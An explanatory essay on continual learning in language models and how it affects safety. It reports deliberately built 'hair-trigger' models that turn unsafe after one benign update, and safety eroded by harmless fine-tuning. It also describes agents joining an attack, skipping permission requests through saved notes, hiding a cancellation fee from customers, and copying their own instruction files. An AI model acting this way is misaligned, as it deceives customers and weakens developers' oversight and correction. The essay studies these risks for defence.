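The tested model had 7 billion parameters and answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before any training. Training on the passage itself raised accuracy only to 33.5%. With implications the model wrote itself, accuracy rose to 39.7%, and with implications written by the much larger GPT-4.1, it rose to 46.3%. After two rounds of the outer loop, the model reached 47.0% with its own implications. Testing one self-edit took 30 to 45 seconds, so a round with 50 passages and five self-edits for each would take two to three hours on a single machine.

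As the model learned a series of passages, its accuracy on the earlier ones gradually fell. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and it is the oldest problem in continual learning. It happens because new updates change the same weights that hold old knowledge, and the score for the new material doesn't measure whether the model retains that knowledge.

SEAL's reward depends only on correct answers, so it would not change if a self-edit also made the model less honest. Even Pope considered AI systems that refine their own training data a riskier route to rapid change than AI systems that do AI research.

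SEAL is a more restricted version of what Pope had in mind, because the experimenters chose the passages and supplied the questions that scored each update. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up, points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program, including one that collects new data or rewrites the software around the model. Both projects limit self-edits to training data and training settings. However, Zweiger and colleagues suggest that a model could also write its own test questions, so that the method would work on text without them. The model would then supply both the training data and the score, leaving outsiders no independent measure of whether the updates had helped.

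### Turning a document into a weight change

A third method skips training at the moment of use. It builds on context distillation, in which one copy of a model answers questions with a document in its context, and a second copy trains to give the same answers without the document. This training moves the document's contents into the second copy's weights, but takes a minute or more per document.

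Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, trained a separate network to predict the result. Their hypernetwork (a network that produces weights for another network) reads a document once and puts out an adapter. If H(d) is the adapter for document d, and q is a question, the aim is:

f(w + H(d), q) ≈ f(w, d and q together)

The changed model should answer without the document as the unchanged model would with it. On a standard reading test, the changed model scored 82.5% as high as a model that could see the text. Making the adapter took less than a second, while ordinary distillation took over 100 seconds and did worse. In another test, the hypernetwork had to store a four-digit number hidden in a long text. It was trained on texts of at most 256 tokens but remained almost perfect on texts of up to about 40,000 tokens, five times the base model's context window.

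The base model in the main experiments had only 2 billion parameters. *Internalizer* (2026) applied the idea to DeepSeek v4 Flash, which has 284 billion. With an adapter for a document it had never seen, the model predicted the document's next token with 84.9% accuracy, about 22 percentage points higher than without the adapter. That shows good recall of the text, but the paper leaves tests on real tasks to future work.

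This method changes the weights without computing any error on the new document, so the critics' argument about constant correction does not apply to it. Charakorn and colleagues recommend it for standing instructions, including safety instructions, which would then no longer take up space in the context. A harmful rule in a company's documents could presumably enter the weights the same way. People could still read the rule in the original document, but not in the adapter.

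### Eight methods compared

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026) compared eight ways of updating a model, using Qwen3-8B for most of the tests. Two methods rewrote the model's instructions without changing its weights, and the other six changed or added weights. The model went through a series of stages, and after each one the researchers tested it on that stage and on earlier and later ones.

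| What changed between stages | A method that did well | A method that did badly |
|---|---|---|
| The subject: using tools, then finance, then biology | Self-distillation ended at or above its starting score on all three | Rewriting the prompt gained almost 40% on finance, then lost nearly all of it |
| Facts on Wikipedia | Reinforcement learning picked up some new facts without damaging old ones | Self-distillation's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 |
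| The year of company reports used to predict share prices | Self-distillation rose to about 62% on future years, from about 50% | Reinforcement learning got worse, because the rewards were mostly noise |

Self-distillation here means training that pulls the model towards the answers it gave at the previous stage. This protects old skills but makes it harder for the model to learn that a fact has changed. Test-time training changed little in any of these settings, as expected, because it starts afresh with each input.

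In another test, agents carried out chains of linked actions in a copy of Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. Fine-tuning on a stronger agent's successful attempts raised the small model's success rate on three-step chains from zero to 40%, but it completed only 6.7% of ten-step chains. Written guidance raised a larger model's success rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%.

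The results come from small models that did not reason in writing, so the ranking may not hold for leading models. None of the tests measured safety. The results suggest that a company would have to choose its method to suit the job, probably by comparing scores on that job.

### What companies use in late 2026

This kind of learning is still mostly confined to research. The Oxford initiative wrote in January 2026 that such learning had not arrived at scale in the most advanced models. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, a later essay by the research group Aether, says continual learning "largely doesn't exist yet" in language models. In October, *Internalizer* still described its network as a basis to build on, not a finished product.

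Customers can pay for fine-tuning, in which they upload examples and receive their own version of a model. Each version's weights stay fixed, so repeated fine-tuning produces a series of releases rather than continuous learning. A company like the one in the sales example could use such a service every night, but there is little evidence that this is common.

The delay has practical causes. According to *Prosaic Continual Learning*, updating a model on what it encountered during use normally causes catastrophic forgetting or allows only very small changes. Providers also save money by processing many people's requests together on one set of weights, and they lose much of that saving if everyone's weights differ. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* therefore expects the first uses to be updates that a provider can compute in advance and share among many customers. It also suggests that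 companies might pay for their own model that keeps training on their code, documents and internal messages.

### Training that comes after safety training

Developers now do safety training near the end of a model's development, so no later training can undo it before release. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls this a last-mover advantage and argues that continual learning removes it. A model that learns on the job gets its most recent updates from its work after release. The developer also loses control over the training data, since it did not choose the customers' conversations and may have no right to read them.

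*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that fine-tuning can erode a model's safe behaviour even when every training example is benign, and treats this as a case of catastrophic forgetting. The model refuses dangerous requests using the same weights it uses for everything else. Fine-tuning it on spreadsheets, for example, changes those weights without giving it any dangerous requests to refuse.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues found in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* that the training examples that most damaged safety were those with large gradients, meaning examples that call for a big change in the weights. These pushed models back towards how they behaved after pretraining, before they were trained to be assistants. Examples with moderate gradients taught the new task with little loss of safety, so a developer could filter the data by gradient size. But filtering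 requires access to the data, and it could not remove the cancellation-fee problem, where the score rewards the harmful behaviour itself.

### Belrose's reply

Belrose does not think learning after release changes the argument much. In reply to Byrnes's newspaper example, Belrose proposed that developers include this learning in their tests by letting copies of the model learn for a while in different environments and seeing what happens. Belrose accepted that online learning (updating a model continually as data arrives) is less stable than training on a fixed dataset, but added that instability harms capability as well as alignment. A critic would need a specific reason to expect it to harm alignment much more than capability, in ways that developers would not notice.

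Another participant in these debates argued that online learning creates no new kind of failure. A model that has learned online for 1,000 steps has had 1,000 more steps of training, and the developer is deploying the result at each moment. The same person still thought online learning was more dangerous than ordinary training, because the model acts in the real world while it learns.

The proposal to test the learning process is sound, and nobody could run a similar test on human evolution. A developer could run 100 copies of the sales assistant through a simulated year and check whether they still mention the fee. The claim about instability is weaker. It fits random damage, which would make a model worse at everything, so customers would soon notice. But the sales assistant gets better at selling as it becomes less honest. Bach and colleagues' result also gives the kind of specific reason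 Belrose asked for. A model that slips back towards its pretrained behaviour would keep most of its knowledge, which came from pretraining, and lose the safe behaviour it learned later.

### Models that fail after one harmless update

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, prove that testing a model before an update cannot guarantee good behaviour after it. They begin with a set O of forbidden pairs, each made up of a question x and an answer y that the model must not give. A model is aligned in the static sense if it gives none of those answers:

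f(w, x) ≠ y for every pair (x, y) in O

Let V be the data for one gradient update. The model is robust if it still gives none of the forbidden answers after this update, whatever the step size. The theorem holds for any non-empty O and V, under mild technical conditions. It shows that static alignment does not imply robustness, and that no black-box test (one that uses only questions and answers) can certify robustness, even with unlimited questions.

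The proof relies on the fact that different weights can compute the same function. Take two tiny networks that multiply their input by a and then by b. The first has a = 1 and b = 2, and the second has a = 10 and b = 0.2. Both double every input, so no question can tell them apart. Now train each on one example, in which the input is 1 and the right output is 3, with half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.01. The slope for each weight depends on the size of the other weight, so the results differ:

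- First network: a = 1.02 and b = 2.01, so the output rises from 2 to 2.05.
- Second network: a = 10.002 and b = 0.3, so the output rises from 2 to 3.00.

Bakman and colleagues do the same with whole layers, using a matrix and its inverse in place of the 10 and the 0.2. If the network has enough spare units, they can choose the matrix so that an update on a harmless example makes the network give a forbidden answer to an unrelated question. The number of forbidden answers they can hide in a network this way can grow in proportion to its number of hidden parameters.

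They then built fragile versions of two real language models. Their training had two aims: the model should behave well with its present weights, and it should behave badly with the weights it would have after one update on 32 ordinary instructions. The table gives the share of safe responses to one set of harmful requests, for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters:

| Data for the single update | Ordinary model | Fragile model |
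|---|---|---|
| No update | 97.5% | 95.4% |
| The 32 instructions used to build the fragile model | 97.3% | 8.5% |
| Other instructions from the same collection | 97.3% | 9.4% |
| Instructions from a different collection | 98.7% | 22.3% |
| School mathematics problems | 97.5% | 92.3% |

Fragile models also began to give dishonest answers and reveal private information they had previously withheld, while their general usefulness stayed largely intact. The researchers could not produce the effect with a step size a tenth as large.

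Bakman and colleagues constructed these models deliberately, and they leave open whether ordinary training ever produces anything similar. The ordinary models in the table hardly changed after one update. The theorem shows that fragile models can exist and escape testing, but not how common they are. Milder fragility does occur without sabotage. In earlier work that Bakman and colleagues cite, overtraining a model on as few as ten harmless examples broke its safeguards.

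Belrose's proposal partly survives this result, because the theorem concerns tests of the model before it updates. A tester who updated the fragile Llama model and then repeated the questions would catch the problem, but only with the right data. A tester who updated it on mathematics problems would have seen 92.3% safe responses and approved a model that fails after an update on everyday instructions. Testing after an update therefore works to the extent that developers can predict what data the model will learn from, which is difficult when customers supply it.

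### Evaluations that expire

Test results for a continually learning model become less valid as the model changes, according to the Oxford initiative. If 500 companies each had a model that updated every minute, they would produce 720,000 versions a day. The keynote talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) notes that many alignment and evaluation methods assume a single, static model.

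One remedy is a drift bound, which triggers new tests when a model has moved too far from the version that passed. The distance is hard to measure because small changes in the weights can have a large effect on the output. In the two tiny networks, no weight moved by more than 0.1, but one output rose by half. Measuring changes in behaviour is better, if the tests include the questions on which behaviour has changed. With constant testing, the model may also learn to pass the tests if they become part of what it learns from. The Oxford initiative hopes that developers will eventually be able to check inside the model whether the mechanisms behind refusals have survived each update, but the tools for this do not exist yet.

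*Angles of attack for continual learning safety* discusses testing whole courses of learning. A model would spend many sessions in a controlled environment, and a second model would train on the records to forecast how the first model's behaviour will develop. The forecasts could fail if tiny differences in early experience lead to large differences later. The essay also suggests running the last tested version alongside the learner and having it take over whenever the learner's output departs too far from what the tested version would produce.

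Developers can also undo updates. The Oxford initiative compares removing a harmful pattern from the weights to brain surgery, which is a fair comparison if the aim is to remove one lesson and keep the rest. Restoring a saved copy is easy, but it loses everything learned since. An adapter made from a single document can be removed without changing the original weights. The sales company could restore Monday's weights on Friday if it had kept them and noticed the problem.

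Another proposal is to repeat character training, the part of post-training that gives a model a stable set of values and manners, at intervals during deployment. The developer would then again be the last to change the model, until the next night's update. Repeating the training would be expensive, and it works on the behaviour that its examples bring out. If none of the examples involves a cancellation fee, the assistant could still fail to mention the fee afterwards, even if it is polite and generally principled. Aether's essay recommends making the original character training harder for later fine-tuning to override. That would also protect models that customers run on their own computers, where the developer cannot repeat the training.

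## Testing the comparison condition by condition

The comparison with evolution could hold for a coding assistant that keeps notes but fail for a sales assistant whose weights change every night, or the reverse. The table gives an assessment, as of late 2026, of how far each of the five conditions behind the human case holds for each of the four ways of learning.

| Condition | Context | One agent's memory | Shared memory | Weight changes |
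|---|---|---|---|---|
| The inner learner is fast | Yes, within one answer | Yes, within days | Yes, within minutes or hours | Yes if updates are automatic, which is rare |
| Gains accumulate | No, they end with the session | Partly, mostly within one kind of job | Partly, over a few sets of agents | Partly, because new lessons can damage old ones |
| The selection criterion omits the outer goal | Sometimes | Often, if feedback covers only task success | Often | Depends on the score |
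| The learner creates new situations | Rarely | Sometimes, through new procedures | Yes, on the July 2026 message board | Possibly, but with little evidence |
| Correction comes too late | Rarely, except in long tasks | Sometimes | More often, because one lesson reaches many agents | Sometimes, and frequent updates may have the wrong target |

Learning in context does not accumulate across sessions, but sessions are getting longer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now succeed half the time on some tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. An agent left alone with a three-day job can do a lot of damage before anyone checks on it, even if it forgets everything afterwards.

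An agent's own memory meets every condition to some degree. Accumulation is the most doubtful condition, because gains in experiments mostly stayed within one kind of job and slowed over time. The third condition depends on feedback. If a company tells its agent only whether it finished the task, the agent will keep whatever helps it finish tasks, and a note such as "no need to ask" will survive because it saves time.

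Shared memory comes closest to culture. On the July board, agents built on one another's discoveries, which led them into situations nobody had tested. But some agents refused to join the attack, so their trained values still had an influence. The people who adopted contraception had no comparable commitment to genetic fitness that might have stopped them.

Nightly updates to a model's weights are faster than natural selection, but they may favour something the developer never wanted, whereas natural selection always favoured fitness.

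One system can also combine several of these ways of learning. An agent might discover a trick in its context and save it to a shared store for other agents to use, and later training might build it into the weights. The OpenAI agents' habit of leaving messages for one another developed roughly this way.

### Pope's billion-fold test

Pope suggests that developers look for a part of the system that updates its parameters about a billion times more often than the outer optimiser does, if they suspect they have accidentally built an inner learner like the one evolution produced. A human brain takes roughly 1.2 billion learning steps for each step of natural selection.

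Taken literally, the check clears every frozen-weight model, because its parameters never change during use. But notes can change what an agent does without changing any parameters, so a fairer version of the test would count each saved note as an inner update. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an agent saves 200 notes a day and its developer releases a new model every 60 days:

200 × 60 = 12,000 notes per release

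If 100,000 such agents share a store, they write:

12,000 × 100,000 = 1.2 billion notes per release

This almost exactly matches Pope's figure for a brain. However, a release involves far more than one step of correction. If the developer trains each new model with 100,000 gradient updates, the ratio falls to:

1.2 billion ÷ 100,000 = 12,000 notes per gradient update

The 60-day interval is realistic. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May, Opus 5 on 24 July and Opus 5.5 on 22 September, at intervals of 57 and 60 days, according to the Chinese news report *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (新智元, 2026). Customers also switch quickly. *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026) reports that models have a half-life of six weeks in data from Vercel, which hosts websites and AI applications. Most of the AI traffic in those data goes to models less than two months old.

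Other ways of counting give very different ratios:

| What counts as an inner update | What counts as an outer update | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| A change to the weights during use | A release | 0 |
| A 27-hour task finished by one agent | A release | 53 |
| A note saved by one agent | A release | 12,000 |
| A token written by one agent | A release | 259 million |
| A note saved by any of 100,000 agents | A release | 1.2 billion |
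| A note saved by any of 100,000 agents | A gradient update | 12,000 |

The second row assumes that the agent works day and night at human speed, and the fourth assumes that it writes 50 tokens per second without a break. METR's task lengths are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the estimated human working times could change these lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size could lower the 53 to 23 or raise it to 123. The ratio varies far more with the choice of what to count, from zero to over a billion.

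Pope's argument is about how much inner learning happens before the outer process takes its next step, so it is better to measure inner learning per release than per gradient update. The 100,000 gradient updates go into the next model, and none of them reaches the current one during its 60 days of use. Correction therefore comes all at once after a long gap, and spreading the updates over the 60 days makes it look steady. The number of updates still affects how much a release can correct, which is far more than one generation of selection could.

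The match with Pope's 1.2 billion is also a coincidence. Pope counted the steps in one brain, so the equivalent for AI is one agent's 12,000 notes. If we counted everyone's learning, even a thousand people would take 1.2 trillion steps per generation.

Many of the notes would also repeat one another. If 100,000 agents each record that a server is slow on Mondays, the store gains 100,000 notes but only one fact. If 1 note in 10,000 contains something new, the 1.2 billion notes contain 120,000 new lessons, and an agent can use only a few of them at once. At no more than 17 bits per token, a context of a million tokens holds at most about 2 megabytes, while the weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 gigabytes. A small note can still have a large effect, because a password takes up only a few bytes and might give the agent access to the payment system.

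Similar problems affect much more careful measurements. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems and found that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute ones is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nobody has worked out how notes convert into ability, so we can't tell from either 12,000 or 1.2 billion whether capability has grown faster than disposition. Pope's test is more useful for the systems it describes, in which both loops change parameters.

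A new release also leaves the old notes in place. If the company switches to a more careful model in the autumn, that model will still find the spring note stating that the team always says yes.

### Values present from the start

A language model has a detailed picture of human values before deployment, whereas nobody had a concept of genetic fitness when human culture took off. A commenter on Byrnes's *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* lists some likely sources of that picture: millions of personal stories with other people's reactions, court judgments, works of philosophy, and sometimes a written specification from the developer. The drives that Ev, Byrnes's fictional designer, gave to humans were crude by comparison.

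Another commenter adds that our drives respond to simple sensations because DNA has little room for anything else. A model's aims, by contrast, can refer to concepts, so an aim such as "do not deceive users" could cover kinds of deception that nobody has thought of yet.

This is probably the most important difference from evolution, but it helps only if training made the model act on these values, not just understand them. The experimental results are mixed. Some agents kept a trained concern for security when instructed to drop it, while another became much less cautious after reading its own notes on software repairs. Released models start from a better position than early humans did, but they can still go wrong.

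### One network for learning and values

Natural selection gave people their drives but could not directly influence which ideas they found convincing. A language model interprets a note with the same weights that hold its trained dispositions. If an honest model reads a note that recommends lying to a customer, its honesty can affect both how it responds and whether it saves the note for later sessions.

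What a model learns after deployment cannot weaken its dispositions while its weights are frozen, but once the weights can change, training on even harmless data can make the model less safe.

The advantage is also smaller when an agent writes its own tools. A tool can run as ordinary code without the model reading it again, so the model's values can't further influence what the tool does. In *SEABench*, updates to tools caused the most safety failures.

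### Bounded and legible updates

People can read, edit and delete notes, but nobody can do the same with a lesson stored in weights. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* distinguishes two properties of an agent's updates, both of which are matters of degree. Updates are bounded if the agent cannot drift arbitrarily far from the version the developer tested, and legible if people can read what the agent has learned.

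A short file of notes is fairly bounded and readable. A small adapter trained on one document is easy to remove but impossible to read. Nightly changes to all the weights are neither bounded nor readable unless the developer adds limits, and the essay expresses the hope that companies will not release such systems to the public.

Legible notes are useful only if somebody reads them. At 20 seconds per note, one person could check a single agent's 12,000 notes in 67 hours. The agents in the example write 1.2 billion notes in 60 days, and checking those would take about 3,300 people a year of full-time work. A company with a large shared store would therefore have to rely on other AI systems to monitor it.

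Text would still be easier to monitor than weights. When a customer uploads data for fine-tuning, the provider can scan all of it at once. Someone who wants to corrupt a continually learning agent could instead feed it one harmless-looking example at a time. If the agent learns through notes, a filter can also check the notes it keeps. A commenter on the essay suggests that what an agent chooses to remember may reveal its values better than its answers do. That seems plausible, although an agent that knew about the monitoring might choose its notes more carefully.

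One disadvantage of text is that an agent could copy the files that contain its instructions and lessons and start new agents with them, without stealing any weights. The essay still favors text overall, because it treats shared memories that people cannot read as a greater concern.

Companies might stop relying on text if changing the weights works much better. Byrnes thinks language models would need continual weight changes to invent whole new fields, if they can do so at all. The essay suggests that companies may keep models that learn this way mostly for internal research and release tested snapshots of them. It also warns that competition, including from open-weight developers, could push companies to release the continually learning models themselves. There is little evidence yet for either prediction.

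### Comparing a copy with the original

A company can easily run the original model alongside the same model with notes. The weights are identical, so any consistent difference in behaviour must come from the notes or something else in the context. Nobody can run this test on humans, because there is no preserved human from 100,000 years ago to compare with modern ones.

The comparison can also help find the harmful note. Suppose an assistant with 12,000 notes has stopped asking for permission. An engineer removes half the notes and repeats the request. If the assistant still doesn't ask, the harmful note is in the remaining half. Otherwise, it is in the removed half. The engineer then splits that half in the same way, and continues until one note is left. Fourteen rounds are enough, because 2¹⁴ is 16,384, which is more than 12,000.

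This search works best when a single note causes the problem every time. Each round needs several trials if the behaviour depends on chance, and the search is more complicated if two notes cause it together. When the learning is stored in weight changes instead of notes, the company can compare saved copies to find the night the behaviour changed, but it cannot remove a single lesson as easily.

Somebody also has to notice that the assistant has stopped asking. Running two copies on the same questions only tests the situations those questions cover. A long history of work can be hard to reproduce in a test, so a developer may have to run the comparison on customers' real memories, which raises privacy concerns.

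### Humans as fresh training runs

Whether Pope's point that each person's brain learns afresh is reassuring about AI depends on how the AI learns.

The objection supports Pope's argument when the model's weights are frozen. A child who grows up with video games can develop a lasting taste for them, but a frozen-weight model keeps the dispositions it got from training, even if its context changes how it acts on them. Such a model may therefore depart less from its developer's goals than humans have departed from maximizing fitness.

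For a model that trains continually, the objection supports the opposing argument. Rewards in the new environment shape the sales assistant directly, much as rewards shape a child. If fresh training explains why humans care so little about fitness, it is also a reason to worry about retraining a model on sales.

A series of model releases may be the closest match. Each new model trains on text that includes more of what earlier models wrote, so it learns in a world that its predecessors have changed. But the developer can choose the training data and test the model before release, which has no equivalent in natural selection.

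### Whether alignment generalises further

The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, argues that Soares and Yudkowsky have the relationship the wrong way round. By alignment, Millidge mainly means the ability to judge whether an outcome is good, which should be easier to learn than the ability to bring that outcome about:

- The reward models that developers use to score answers are often small additions to a language model, sometimes only a single layer, and they work well without much training effort.
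- Checking is often easier than finding. It usually takes less work to verify a mathematical proof than to discover one.
- A system that is unsure whether an outcome is good can play safe by assuming that it is bad. Uncertainty about how to achieve something is harder to deal with, because the system may have to explore.
- People are much better at criticising outcomes than at producing them.
- Young children know what they want long before they are able to get it.

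Millidge adds that models need almost no extra training to learn about values, because people constantly write about them. A preference can apply to things that nobody can do yet. Byrnes illustrates this with a super-plague, which he firmly opposes even though he has no idea how to make one.

This is a good reason to expect capable models to understand what people want, but a weaker reason to expect them to act on it. In the simulated investment fund, several agents correctly identified their goal but kept shares that worked against it. Millidge admits not fully understanding how to instil values in systems that act partly from habit rather than planning. Millidge also warns that a model trained hard against a reward model may find and exploit the reward model's errors.

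*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* argues that the main obstacle to alignment was never AI systems misunderstanding their supervisors. Training favours simple solutions, which helps intelligent behaviour carry over to new situations, but the essay claims that this helps aligned behaviour less. If so, a model could understand people's wishes perfectly without adopting them.

Byrnes replies that learners which accumulate ideas keep changing their own situation, and that a motive to be helpful would have to survive these changes. He sees a worrying pattern in human history, in which inventions such as social media and fentanyl satisfy our drives more and more directly. Individuals can resist, and most people don't want to take cocaine, but cultures still seem to drift in that direction.

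He considers three grounds for optimism:

- People might stay involved at every step and say what they want whenever a new option appears. Byrnes agrees that this is how people used AI when he wrote, but doubts that it will last.
- An AI might be inventive only about the problem it is given, such as designing a protein, and not about new ways to satisfy its own drives. He considers this neither safe by default nor hopeless.
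- Developers might give an AI the right goal explicitly, which Ev could not do with fitness. Byrnes leans towards pessimism here, because there is no precedent for a goal that has to survive unlimited learning.

When Byrnes wrote, he thought public models could hardly accumulate ideas on their own beyond a context window. Persistent memory and the July message board have weakened that claim, which makes his worry more relevant to current systems.

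In the same discussion, a commenter suggested that models would improve gradually, giving developers time to learn from each generation. Byrnes replied that this is a different kind of progress, because people give each new model more layers, data or training. Humans went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with basically the same brains. The equivalent for AI would be a model improving with the same weights. So far, the measured gains of that kind are substantial on particular tasks but nowhere near that scale.

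### Christiano's low-stakes condition

Developers can tolerate some mistakes in a system's disposition if they can correct those mistakes before they add up to serious harm. In *Low stakes alignment*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sets out the conditions for this. A situation is low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters very much, so only average behaviour over a long period counts. That period must be much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. AI systems must also be unable to corrupt their training or seize control before the retraining takes effect.

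When these conditions hold, developers don't have to anticipate every new situation. The system may behave badly when its circumstances change, but retraining on what happened will eventually fix this, and the damage in the meantime will be small.

Christiano also gives a formal version. Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost, and let k be the delay before retraining catches up, counted in decisions. Over T decisions, the goal is to keep the total loss, compared with an aligned system, to roughly:

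ρ × k × √T

The loss grows more slowly than the number of decisions, so the average loss per decision falls. But a system that can lose at most ρ per decision cannot lose more than ρ × T altogether. Ignoring constant factors, the formula therefore guarantees something useful only when k × √T is smaller than T, or:

T > k²

If an agent makes 200 decisions a day and is corrected only by a new release every 60 days, k is 12,000, and the guarantee becomes useful after 144 million decisions, which would take the agent almost 2,000 years. If editing its notes every day could correct it as well as retraining does, k would be 200, and the guarantee would become useful after 40,000 decisions, or 200 days. This is a worst-case guarantee, and a well-trained agent should do much better. The calculation still shows how much it helps to correct an agent more often, and why a busier agent, which makes more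 decisions between releases, needs more frequent correction.

Learning after release can also raise ρ, for example when the coding assistant's notes begin to include instructions for changing the live payment system. The company can lower ρ again by limiting payments, keeping backups and requiring approval for anything it cannot undo.

Christiano's mathematical argument applies to a simpler class of learning problems than neural networks, though he gives reasons to expect something similar for them. It also assumes a good training objective, which the sales assistant lacks.

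Christiano describes a world where safeguards make every large change slow, so an AI can cause harm only in thousands of tiny steps. If people can't understand the individual steps, they may approve every one. One commenter on the post thinks existing methods are good enough to consider the low-stakes problem solved, but that is too optimistic if nobody can tell that things are getting worse.
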